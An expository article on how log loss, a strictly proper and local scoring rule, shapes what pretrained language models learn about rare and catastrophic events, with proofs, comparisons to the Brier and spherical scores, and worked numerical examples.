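# How log loss shapes what pretrained models learn about rare and catastrophic events

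## What do log loss, locality and a rare event mean for a language model?

A language model is a computer program that gives a probability to every possible piece of text. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as language models. Their developers first train a large neural network to predict the next word of existing documents. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. The developers then turn the base model into a usable assistant with a shorter round of training called fine-tuning.

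Throughout pretraining, a language model's predictions are scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss grows without limit as this probability approaches zero. It doesn't depend on how the model divided the remaining probability among other words, a property statisticians call locality. Both properties seem as if they should matter for rare and catastrophic events, though explaining how takes some technical background.

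### Next-token prediction

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build a vocabulary of tokens. The software repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new symbol. With "d" standing for "ab", the string "abcababc" shrinks to "dcddc". For English, the vocabulary grows from roughly a hundred characters to tens of thousands of tokens. The most common words get their own tokens, but a rarer word often breaks into several, so the model needs several predictions in a row to produce it.

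At each position the network computes one number per token in the vocabulary, its logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$P(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and −5. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.0067, and dividing each by the total gives 73%, 27% and 0.07%. Exponentials are always positive, so no token ever gets a probability of exactly zero, however absurd it would be in context. That floor comes from the softmax. It would still be there if developers swapped log loss for some other score, and the choice of score affects only how far above zero each probability ends up.

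The chain rule of probability extends this from single tokens to whole texts:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

A language model computes a text's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, because listing a probability for every possible text is impractical. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{470}$ texts of a hundred tokens. The product shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. If every token in a hundred-token paragraph had a probability of one half, which would make it quite predictable prose, the whole paragraph would have a probability of about $8\times10^{-31}$. Almost any long text is therefore extremely improbable as an exact string.

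### Log loss and KL divergence

Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so the log losses of the tokens in a document add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole document. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) sets out this identity formally. Minimising log loss is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing the model that makes the observed data most probable. In machine-learning papers, log loss is also called cross-entropy loss or negative log-likelihood. It is measured in nats per token with natural logarithms, or bits per token with base 2.

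Some of the loss is unavoidable, because a writer could have continued in more than one way. Suppose that after a certain phrase writers use one word 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. A model with exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.325 nats. That figure is the entropy of the true distribution, and no model can beat it. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two words averages 0.693. The difference, 0.368, is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the expected extra log loss from predicting with the model's distribution $Q$ instead of the true distribution $P$:

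$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so lowering the log loss means lowering the KL divergence. The average in the formula runs over $P$, so if the model gives zero probability to something that does occur, the divergence is infinite. If it gives probability to something that never occurs, the sum contains no term for the mistake, and the divergence rises only because less probability is left for things that do occur.

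### Strict propriety

Log loss is a scoring rule, a function that grades a predicted probability distribution once the outcome is known. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the subject to 1950, when Glenn Brier looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Such a rule is now called strictly proper, which means that its expected value is best only when the forecast equals the true distribution.

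Some natural scoring rules fail this test. A forecaster paid in proportion to the probability she gave the actual outcome can earn more by exaggerating. If the true chances are 60% and 40%, an honest forecast earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while claiming certainty in the likelier outcome earns 0.60. Under log loss, the honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.67 nats, and the claim of certainty has an infinite one. This matters for pretraining because nobody can show the model the true distribution. Each context usually comes with a single continuation, and strict propriety makes the average loss over many such cases favour the true frequencies.

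The guarantee that comes with a strictly proper score covers only the best possible forecast, though, and real networks fall short of it. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The main alternatives to log loss are the Brier score, the spherical score and, for numerical outcomes, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, illustrates this with outcomes from a standard bell curve and two faulty forecasts, one too wide and the other too narrow by the same factor. Log loss and a continuous version of the Brier score rate the wide forecast better, CRPS rates the narrow one better, and the spherical score rates them equally. Du warns against concluding from this example that a score favours wide or narrow forecasts in general.

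### Locality and the unbounded penalty

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) uses an imaginary match between Brazil and Ghana, which Brazil wins, to explain how a football prediction tournament is scored. Four of its six forecasters are enough to illustrate locality. The Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is coded as 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else. MacKay halves the Brier score and flips the signs of both scores so that higher is better; the table gives both as losses, without the halving.

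| Forecaster | Brazil wins | Draw | Ghana wins | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| D | 55% | 45% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| F | 0% | 100% | 0% | infinite | 2.00 |

B and C both gave Brazil, the winner, a 50% chance, so their log losses are identical. Their Brier scores differ because B put the other 50% on the draw, while C split it between two outcomes. Log loss is a local score, which means it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score is non-local because it also depends on how the forecaster spread probability over the other outcomes. Apart from rescaling, log loss is the only strictly proper score that is local when there are three or more outcomes. The distinction disappears with two outcomes, because the probability of one determines the probability of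 the other.

MacKay finds the Brier result a bit unfair to D, who gave the actual winner a higher probability than C did but still scores worse. But only C gave Ghana any chance of winning. If Ghana had won, C's log loss would have been 1.61 and the other three forecasters' losses would have been infinite. When Brazil wins, C's log loss is no lower for having allowed for Ghana. The same is true of rare events in general under a local score. Probability assigned to a disaster improves the score only if the disaster happens.

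At every step, a language model assigns probability to tens of thousands of outcomes that don't occur. If a document reads "the meeting is on Thursday" and the model gave "Thursday" 30%, the log loss is the same whether most of the other 70% was on "Wednesday" or on "giraffe". *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) makes the general point that cross-entropy does not depend on the geometry of the outcomes, meaning which of them lie near each other.

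Forecaster F's log loss is infinite because he gave the winner a probability of zero, and no run of good forecasts afterwards can repair his average. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) records an old complaint that log loss is unbounded and too sensitive to small changes in the forecast. MacKay has some sympathy for the infinite penalty, since a gambler who stakes all his money on the wrong result has nothing left to bet. Statisticians avoid the problem by following Cromwell's rule, which is never to forecast a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Apart from the rounding of very small numbers, a softmax never outputs exactly 0 or 1 either, so the penalty in training can be large but not infinite.

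Log loss is local and its penalty is unbounded, but these are separate properties. The rule from the 60/40 example, which scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the outcome, is local and bounded, although it isn't proper. Adding the Brier score to log loss gives a score that is strictly proper and unbounded but not local. If a model keeps some probability on unlikely continuations, the steep penalty near zero may well be the reason, and locality may have nothing to do with it. So anyone who makes a claim about log loss and rare events has to specify which property is responsible, and needs separate evidence for each.

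### Three senses of "rare"

People who discuss language models and rare events can mean quite different things, and findings about one often don't apply to the others.

A rare string is a piece of text that seldom or never occurs. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) give two sentences that have probably never appeared in any sample of English. One describes a pond in Parc Lafontaine full of Diet Coke, and the other is a garble that begins "Certain nak indicate liberationing". Most readers would agree that the Diet Coke sentence is far more probable, and a good model should assign it a much higher probability. Sentences like it make up the tail, the many outcomes that are individually improbable. In natural language, the tail holds a significant share of the total probability. Single words follow a similar pattern, known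 as Zipf's law, in which a few words are very common and a great many are very rare. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) reports that language models do markedly worse on rare words.

Major earthquakes are rare. MacKay imagines a forecaster whose correct probability for one is below one in a million most of the time. The word "earthquake" is not rare, because journalists write about the days when the ground shakes and ignore the others. A pretrained model's probabilities reflect what people write. Aboulalaâ explains that if the model gives a token 70%, that number estimates how often the token follows such a context. It is not a degree of belief in any statement, and no term in the training objective refers to the world. A model can be perfectly calibrated on tokens, meaning that its probabilities match the observed frequencies, and still give a high probability to a falsehood that people often repeat.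 Some documents state how often earthquakes happen, so a model may learn the rate from them, but it would be learning what people wrote about the rate.

A rare output is one that the model itself seldom produces. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a small model trained on children's stories generates text that is very hard to read. For safety, the concern is harmful outputs that are too rare to show up in testing. Evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, while deployed models handle billions a day. Suppose a model produces a harmful output once per billion requests on average. A test of 10,000 requests has a 99.999% chance of missing the problem, but over a billion requests the chance of at least one harmful output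 is about 63%.

The unbounded penalty is also a problem when estimating such probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) looked at outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some estimation methods return exactly zero for these outputs, which makes a standard measure of the methods' accuracy infinite, so they built a proper score that stays finite at zero. This score grades estimates of the model's behaviour and is not used to train the model.

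A model can rarely produce an output even when the string is common in text and the event it describes is common in the world. Crude insults, for example, are common online and in life, but a polished assistant almost never produces one. Dorman and colleagues observe that undesirable outputs are often frequent in freshly trained models and that later training makes them rare. The sampling method also affects which outputs appear. Nucleus sampling, a common setting, keeps only the most probable tokens, enough to make up perhaps 90% or 95% of the total probability, and discards the rest before choosing. A token can thus have a positive probability in the model but no chance of being chosen at that step.

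### Two senses of "hedging"

Distributional hedging means keeping probability on many possible outcomes instead of committing to one, as forecaster C did. Verbal hedging means expressing doubt in words, such as "possibly" or "I am not sure". Linguists have studied verbal hedging since 1973, when George Lakoff treated hedges as words that make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) takes his work as its starting point.

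How sure a language model sounds can be almost unrelated to how confident it is. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They asked a model the same question many times and took its confidence in an answer to be the share of sampled answers that did not contradict it. They compared this with how sure the wording sounded, using a scale from psycholinguistics on which "possible" corresponds to roughly 40–55% and "very likely" to 80–90%. A score of 1 means that wording and confidence match, and 0.5 means that they are unrelated. Three fine-tuned models scored 0.52 or 0.53 on a set of factual questions. Asking the models to express uncertainty raised their scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59.

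In one of their examples, a model asked who directed "Two of Us" answered flatly that Bruce Beresford did. When the prompt also requested expressions of uncertainty, the same model named John Henderson and added a disclaimer. The first answer gave no sign of the uncertainty already present in the model's distribution.

These models had already been fine-tuned, so the experiment can't settle where the mismatch began, but there is reason to expect some of it from pretraining alone. Log loss acts directly on distributional hedging because the score depends on how the model spreads probability. A verbal hedge is just more tokens to predict, so the model lowers its loss by predicting "possibly" where human writers tended to put it. Those writers may not have been uncertain in the same places as the model.

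## Why is log loss the only proper score that ignores outcomes that did not happen?

Statisticians usually cite Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, for the theorem that log loss is the only strictly proper local score when there are three or more outcomes. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, instead credits Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who published a proof in 1966. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces*, give the exact form. Suppose the loss when outcome $x$ occurs depends only on $x$ and on $q_x$, the probability the forecaster gave it. Then the score is proper if and only if it equals

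$$a(x)-\lambda\ln q_x,\qquad \lambda>0$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the units. The term $a(x)$ can add more loss for some outcomes than for others, but it doesn't depend on the forecast, so it doesn't change which forecast is best.

Because $\lambda$ has to be the same for every outcome, developers have few ways to give catastrophes extra weight. For example, multiplying the log loss by ten whenever the outcome is a disaster makes the score improper. If the disaster's true probability is 1%, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is 9.2%.

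### The proof

Let the true probabilities be $p_1,\dots,p_n$ and the forecast $q_1,\dots,q_n$. To keep things simple, suppose the score charges $f(q_i)$ when outcome $i$ occurs, with the same function $f$ for every outcome. The expected loss is then

$$\sum_i p_i f(q_i)$$

The forecast has to sum to one, so the forecaster can raise one probability only by lowering another. If she moves a sliver of probability from outcome $j$ to outcome $i$, the expected loss changes at the rate $p_i f'(q_i)-p_j f'(q_j)$. At the best forecast no such move helps, so $p_i f'(q_i)$ has the same value for every outcome. (This is the condition that the method of Lagrange multipliers gives.) A proper score makes the honest forecast best, which means that the condition must hold when $q=p$:

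$$p_i f'(p_i)=p_j f'(p_j)$$

This must hold for every true distribution. Take any two positive numbers $x$ and $y$ that add up to less than 1. With three outcomes, some distribution gives the outcomes probabilities $x$, $y$ and $1-x-y$, so $x f'(x)=y f'(y)$. Numbers such as 0.7 and 0.6 can't both appear in one distribution, but each can appear with 0.1, so the equality holds for them too. Therefore $x f'(x)$ has the same value, which we can call $-\lambda$, for every $x$ between 0 and 1. Then $f'(x)=-\lambda/x$, so $f(x)$ must be $-\lambda\ln x$ plus a constant. Finally, $\lambda$ must be positive, or forecasters would do better by giving less probability to what happens.

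This argument assumes that $f$ has a derivative. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* showed that the assumption is unnecessary, because a local score must be differentiable if it is strictly decreasing in the probability and strictly proper for three outcomes.

A family of proper scores in Waghmare and Ziegel's review makes it easier to see why other scores fail to be local. Each member starts from a concave function $g$, and the loss when $y$ occurs is

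$$g'(q_y)+\sum_x\bigl[g(q_x)-q_x\,g'(q_x)\bigr]$$

The sum is a correction that depends on the whole forecast. With $g(u)=-u^2$, the first term is $-2q_y$, which on its own is the improper score that gives forecasters an incentive to claim certainty. The correction, $\sum_x q_x^2$, removes that incentive by penalizing concentrated probability. Together they make the Brier score, apart from a constant. With $g(u)=-u\ln u$, the correction is $\sum_x q_x$, and log loss is local because this sum is 1 for every forecast.

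### Yes-or-no questions

The proof requires a third outcome to take up the remaining probability. With only two outcomes, the condition is just $x f'(x)=(1-x)f'(1-x)$, which many functions satisfy. The two-outcome Brier score, $2(1-q)^2$, satisfies it because both sides equal $-4x(1-x)$. McCutcheon gives another example, a strictly proper score that jumps at probabilities of one third and two thirds.

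For a two-outcome question like "Will a major earthquake strike this region next year?", every score is local. Scores still differ in their bounds, because the Brier score can't exceed 2 and log loss has no maximum. They also differ in curvature, meaning how quickly the expected loss rises as the forecast moves away from the truth. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected extra Brier loss is $2(p-q)^2$, which depends only on the gap. The expected extra log loss is roughly $(p-q)^2/\bigl(2p(1-p)\bigr)$ when the gap is small compared with both $p$ and $1-p$, so the same gap adds more expected log loss when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. Bickel notes that log loss, the Brier score and the spherical score always rank forecasters in the same order on a two-outcome question, but the rankings can differ when the scores are averaged over many questions.

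The exception for two outcomes matters little in language model pretraining. Even where a document answers a yes-or-no question, the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, including "maybe" and "unlikely". Catastrophes also vary in severity. A forecaster who has to divide "yes" into a moderate earthquake and a severe one has three outcomes to consider, so the theorem applies again.

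### An unbounded penalty without locality

Anyone who wants a score to be strictly proper and local for three or more outcomes has to accept an unbounded penalty. The reverse isn't true. Setting $g(u)=\sqrt{u}$ in the family above gives

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{q_y}}+\frac12\sum_x\sqrt{q_x}$$

This score is strictly proper and depends on the whole forecast, and its penalty grows far faster than log loss. If a forecaster gives an outcome one chance in a million and it occurs, the log loss is 13.8 nats, while the first term of this score alone is 500.

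### Learning about outcomes that did not happen

Log loss scores only the probability given to the outcome that happened, but it can teach a model a whole distribution because the probabilities must sum to one and each outcome happens at some point over many draws. If $p$ is the true probability and $q$ the forecast, moving probability from outcome $j$ to outcome $i$ lowers the expected loss at the rate $p_i/q_i-p_j/q_j$. A forecaster who gives an outcome too little probability can therefore lower the expected loss by moving some there from outcomes with lower ratios. No such move helps once all the ratios are equal, and the forecast then matches the true distribution.

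This works only for outcomes that occur. In training, the frequencies in the data stand in for the true probabilities. If two outcomes never appear, both ratios are zero, and moving probability between them doesn't change the training loss. LeBrun and colleagues' sentence about a pond full of Diet Coke and their garbled one about "liberationing" are an example. If neither is in the data, a model could swap their probabilities without changing the loss. Good models prefer the Diet Coke sentence because it shares patterns with sentences that do appear.

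A non-local score wouldn't settle whether the sensible sentence is likelier than the garbled one either. The Brier score depends on how the model divides probability between them, but its correction term is lowest when they get equal shares, so it would push the model towards treating them alike. The data contain no direct evidence either way, so a preference has to come from how the network generalises or from assumptions built into the score.

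In *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning*, Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner use an extreme case to show that locality and strict propriety aren't enough for good learning. A million outcomes are equally likely, but a forecaster rules out one of them and spreads her probability evenly over the rest. A sample of 10,000 draws has a 99% chance of not including the excluded outcome. If it doesn't, her average log loss on the sample is about a millionth of a nat lower than that of the true distribution, although her expected loss is infinite.

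Haghtalab and colleagues point out that the forecaster doesn't need to assign an exact zero, which a softmax never outputs. A small enough positive probability can make the gap arbitrarily large, though still finite. In this example, the forecaster would have to give the outcome a probability of around $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ to raise her expected loss by even one nat. For real networks, the more realistic worry is a model that is badly wrong about one rare outcome while its average loss hardly changes.

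Log loss has two of the three further properties that Haghtalab and colleagues ask for. First, a forecast's expected loss exceeds that of the true distribution by at least half the square of the total absolute difference between the two. Second, a moderate sample is very likely to expose a forecast that is far from the truth by this measure, however many outcomes there are. Such a sample can miss the forecaster who excluded one outcome in a million, because her forecast is extremely close to the truth by the same measure. Log loss lacks the third property, a guarantee that the average loss on a small sample is near the expected loss. No other local score is strictly proper, so no local score has all these properties unless the sample grows in line with the number of outcomes.

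Their remedy is to consider only calibrated forecasts, meaning that the outcomes to which a forecast gives probability $t$ must have an average true probability of $t$. For example, if the true probabilities are one third and two thirds, the only calibrated forecasts are the true one and an even split. A calibrated forecast over $N$ outcomes must give each at least $1/N$ of its true probability, which rules out a forecaster who gives zero probability to a possible outcome. The restriction also makes many local scores besides log loss strictly proper, including the log log loss, $\ln\ln(1/q)$. But ordinary training with log loss doesn't guarantee this kind of calibration, so the result doesn't automatically apply to language models.

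They want alternatives to log loss for a practical reason. They fitted a simple model of three-character sequences to English words mixed with 12% French and German ones. The model trained with log loss had an average log loss of 11.25. An alternative model had a worse log loss, 12.26, but did better on log log loss and at imitating common English words. The model trained with log loss was somewhat less accurate on common words because it had to avoid giving the foreign ones very low probabilities. Someone who cares about rare events might accept that trade-off, and a modern language model has far more capacity, so it may not lose much accuracy on common words. Since log log loss is also local and unbounded, the experiment helps show how steep the penalty should be but doesn't test whether the loss should be local.

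### Locality makes long texts cheap to score

A program can compute the log loss of a hundred-token text from a hundred numbers, the probability of each token given the ones before it. Computing the Brier score of the same text as a single outcome would require the sum of the squared probabilities of all the texts of that length, of which there are about $10^{470}$. McCutcheon makes the same argument with a knockout tournament of 64 competitors, which can unfold in $2^{63}$ ways. Under log loss, a forecaster can give probabilities match by match, and the 63 losses add up to the loss for the whole tournament.

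Brier scores can be added up step by step, but the result is a different score. In McCutcheon's example, two forecasters predict rain in New York and Tokyo, which they treat as independent events. It rains in both cities.

| Chance of rain (New York, Tokyo) | Brier, summed over cities | Brier, four joint outcomes | Log loss, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| 1/3, 4/5 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 1.32 |

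One forecaster gets the better Brier score when the cities are scored separately, and the other does when they are scored jointly. Log loss ranks the forecasters the same way in both cases. So splitting a word into two tokens doesn't change a language model's log loss on that word as long as the tokens' probabilities multiply to the word's original probability, but it can change the total Brier score.

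Log loss takes less computation than the Brier score for whole texts. For a single token, the Brier score also takes little computation, because the softmax has already computed a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Log loss needs the softmax too, because it can't be calculated from probabilities known only up to a common factor, as Dawid and colleagues note. *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) studies scores for numerical outcomes that are local in a looser sense, such as Hyvärinen's. These use the slope and curvature of the forecast at the outcome, and can be calculated without knowing the common factor.

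### The case for locality

I. J. Good proposed log loss as a score in 1952, and its defenders have mostly based their arguments on information. McCutcheon illustrates this with a guessing game. Someone picks a number from 1 to 1024, and each well-chosen question halves the possibilities, which doubles the probability of the right number and yields one bit. Log loss in base 2 is the number of bits the forecaster still had to learn when the outcome arrived. Bernardo connected this to decision theory by showing that a scientist who maximises expected information also maximises expected utility, provided that the utility function is local, a constraint he considers reasonable.

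Du adds that differences in log loss are easy to interpret. A forecaster who beats another by one bit on average typically gave twice as much probability to what happened. A difference in Brier scores can't be interpreted this way unless we know the true distribution. Log loss comparisons also stay the same when the outcome is recorded on a different scale. By contrast, Du shows that CRPS can favour one forecaster when the outcome is recorded as wind speed and another when it is recorded as wind power, which depends on the cube of speed. This matters less for text because tokens have no scale.

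McCutcheon's most persuasive argument uses an example in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a 70% chance, but Amy thinks the die has a one-third chance of showing six, and Beatrice thinks one half. The coin lands heads. Their log losses are equal, but Amy's Brier score is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135. Lower is better, so Amy does worse because of her opinion about a die that was never rolled. The same reasoning applies to disasters. A year without an earthquake provides no evidence about how severe one would have been, so it's hard to see why a forecaster's views on severity should affect her score for that year.

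A supporter of the Brier score can answer that it is strictly proper, so if Amy is right about the die, she'll more than make up the difference when the coin lands tails. Bickel's data suggest that such anomalies tend to average out. Over five years, 1,030 Stanford students assigned probabilities to the four possible answers on each question of a multiple-choice exam. The correlation between the rankings under log loss and the Brier score fell as low as 0.906 on individual questions but was 0.991 for total scores. But catastrophes may be too rare for the anomalies to average out.

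Du also objects to the rankings that non-local scores can produce. He calls a score "implausible" if, for any ratio you choose, one forecast can give the outcome that many times more probability than another and still score worse. The Brier score (in its continuous version), the spherical score and CRPS all have this property. This objection shouldn't much trouble someone who rejects locality, because it nearly restates that these scores depend on more than the probability given to the outcome. Du's example for CRPS is harder to dismiss. Two forecasts have the same two-peaked shape, but one is centred on 0, in the gap between its peaks, while the other has a peak near 0. If the outcome is 0, CRPS gives the better score to the first forecast, which gave 0 almost no probability, because 0 is that forecast's median.

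### The case against it

Selten (1998) defends the Brier score in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*. As McCutcheon quotes him, he finds log loss "too sensitive with respect to differences between very small probabilities". Theories rarely give good reasons for choosing a probability of $10^{-5}$ over $10^{-10}$, yet under log loss that choice can decide which theory scores better. Selten also wants errors to be symmetric, so that if one of two theories is right, the other counts as equally far from the truth whichever one it is. Log loss is asymmetric, since predicting 1/2 when the true probability is 1/4 raises the expected loss by 0.131 nats, while predicting 1/4 when it is 1/2 raises it by 0.144. The expected Brier loss rises by 0.125 in both cases.

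McCutcheon replies that the sensitivity is mostly harmless. Suppose a tossed coin has a $10^{-5}$ chance of landing on its edge or otherwise spoiling the toss, and a forecaster says $10^{-10}$. Her expected loss rises by only about 0.0001 nats, because the outcome is so rare. This is a fair answer for long-run averages, but Selten was worried about comparing theories on the data one actually has. If the coin does land on its edge, her loss on that toss is 11.5 nats higher than that of a rival who said $10^{-5}$. Even if she does 0.01 nats better than the rival on every ordinary toss, she needs 1,150 of them to catch up.

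Selten objects to the steepness of the penalty, and his objection applies equally to yes-or-no questions, where every score is local. With more than two outcomes, Bernardo's theorem implies that no bounded score is both local and strictly proper, so anyone who finds the steep penalty unacceptable also has to give up locality.

Other critics object to locality itself. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, point out that log loss ignores the probabilities of events that could have happened but didn't, and Waghmare and Ziegel describe its penalties as harsh on forecasts that were close overall. If a magnitude 8.0 earthquake strikes, two forecasters who each gave exactly that magnitude a 0.1% chance get the same log loss, even if one had put most of her probability on 7.9 and the other on no earthquake. Only the first had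 given a useful warning. Their Brier scores are also identical if each put the same amount on her favourite and divided the rest in the same proportions, because the Brier score doesn't account for how close outcomes are to each other. A score needs some measure of distance between outcomes, as CRPS has, to give credit for the near miss.

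## How strongly does log loss punish a wrong probability for a rare event?

A forecaster who gives a rare event far too little probability incurs a large loss if it happens. If she gives 1 in a million to an event with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, her loss when it happens is 4.6 nats higher than if she had given the true probability. This is the natural logarithm of 100, the factor by which her probability was too low, and each further factor of ten would add another 2.3 nats. But training minimises the average loss, and the mistake adds very little to that because the event happens so rarely.

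### The average penalty

Write $p$ for the event's true probability and $mp$ for the forecast, so that $m$ is 1/100 for a hundredfold underestimate and 100 for a hundredfold overestimate. When the event happens, the error adds $-\ln m$ to the log loss. When it doesn't, the error adds $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-mp}$, which is about $(m-1)p$ if both probabilities are small. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives the expected excess log loss:

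$$p(-\ln m)+(1-p)(m-1)p\;\approx\;p\,(m-1-\ln m)$$

This is the KL divergence for a yes-or-no question. The squared error in the event's probability is $p^2(m-1)^2$, which the two-outcome Brier score counts twice. For a true probability of 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| Forecast | Expected excess log loss (nats) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.00000001 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00036 | 0.00000001 |
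| 1 in 5,000 | 0.00003 | 0.00000001 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0095 | 0.0001 |

If an event's true probability is 1 in 10,000, forecasts of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million are both wrong by a factor of 100, but the overestimate raises expected log loss above its minimum by 26 times as much. The overestimate is worse because it takes almost a full percentage point of probability away from the outcome that nearly always occurs. Even a forecast of 1 in $10^{45}$ would have a slightly lower expected log loss than a forecast of 1 in 100.

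The first three forecasts have almost the same squared error. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) work through an example with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, comparable to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. They point out that the Brier score depends on the absolute error, while log loss depends on the relative error. As a result, for any event with a probability below one half, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability.

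Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, thinks the Brier score is unsuitable because it can rank a forecast of 0 above a nonzero forecast for an event that can happen. When the true chance is 1 in 10, it ranks a forecast of 0 above a forecast of 1 in 4. He calls the forecast of 0 "a disaster", since the event happens in about one of every ten trials. The Brier score also ranks 0 above 1 in 400 when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. His objection concerns the ranking of two wrong forecasts. The true probability would score better on average than either of them under both the Brier score and log loss.

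Nats and squared probabilities are different units, so 0.00036 and 0.00000001 aren't directly comparable, but we can compare how the two scores rank the same pair of errors. Suppose two models each predict a 50% event and a 1 in 10,000 event equally often. The first assigns 51% to the 50% event and gets the rare event right. The second gets the 50% event right but puts the rare one at 1 in a million. Log loss ranks the first model ahead, because its error adds 0.0002 nats and the second model's adds 0.00036. The Brier score reverses that ranking, because the first model's squared error is 10,000 times as large.

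The advantage of log loss here is relative, and the absolute penalties soon become negligible as events get rarer. If an event has a probability of 1 in a billion, a hundredfold underestimate adds about 0.0000000036 nats to the average loss, and a hundredfold overestimate adds about 0.00000009. By comparison, the model in *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a complete training run, had a loss of 2.58 nats per token on held-out text after training on 400 billion tokens. The underestimate would increase that loss by about one part in 700 million.

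Much of a model's loss is unavoidable, so it is fairer to compare the loss the underestimate adds with the avoidable part. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured a loss of 0.638 bits per byte of text for Kimi-K2-Base, a large open model. Their working estimate of the unavoidable loss, extrapolated from the losses of published models, is 0.593 bits per byte. The gap is about 0.03 nats per byte, which is still millions of times larger than the loss the underestimate adds.

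An error that adds very little to the average loss can still produce a lot of evidence over a long training run. Suppose a token has a 1 in a billion chance of appearing at every position. Over 400 billion tokens it would appear about 400 times, and underestimating its probability by a factor of 100 would add about 1,450 nats to the total loss. That is overwhelming evidence against the underestimate, even though the total loss over the run is about a trillion nats. A developer who looks only at the average loss would never notice the error, but training might still correct it if the token appears often enough. This example is about the probability that a token appears in text, which is not the same as the probability that an event happens in the world.

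### Equal errors in opposite directions

Log loss has a reputation for favouring cautious forecasts, which seems hard to square with its heavier penalty on a hundredfold overestimate. The reputation has a mathematical basis in Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, which compares forecasts that miss the truth by the same number of percentage points in opposite directions. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and one forecaster says 5% while another says 15%. Their expected extra losses are:

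| Score | Says 5% | Says 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.0207 | 0.0109 |
| Brier score | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| Spherical score | 0.0015 | 0.0019 |

The spherical score is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities; the table flips its sign to make it a loss. The 15% forecast is closer to an even split, so it has higher entropy, meaning it is more uncertain. Machete proves that in such pairs log loss always ranks the more uncertain forecast ahead, the spherical score ranks the less uncertain one ahead, and the Brier score ties them. Log loss can even rank a more uncertain forecast ahead when its error is somewhat larger, and in this example it ranks 15% ahead of 6%.

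Machete's result and the 26-fold difference are compatible because Machete compares forecasts that are wrong by the same amount, while the 26-fold difference compares forecasts that are wrong by the same factor. If the true probability is 10%, forecasts of 5% and 15% are wrong by the same amount, but the first is too low by a factor of 2 and the second is too high by a factor of only 1.5. For an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance, Machete's comparison covers only forecasts below 2 in 10,000, because the matching underestimate would otherwise be zero or negative. Within that range, underestimates do have the higher expected log loss. For example, a forecast of 0.1 in 10,000 has about five times the expected excess log loss of a forecast of 1.9 in 10,000. But a tenfold overestimate has nearly five times the expected excess log loss of a tenfold underestimate.

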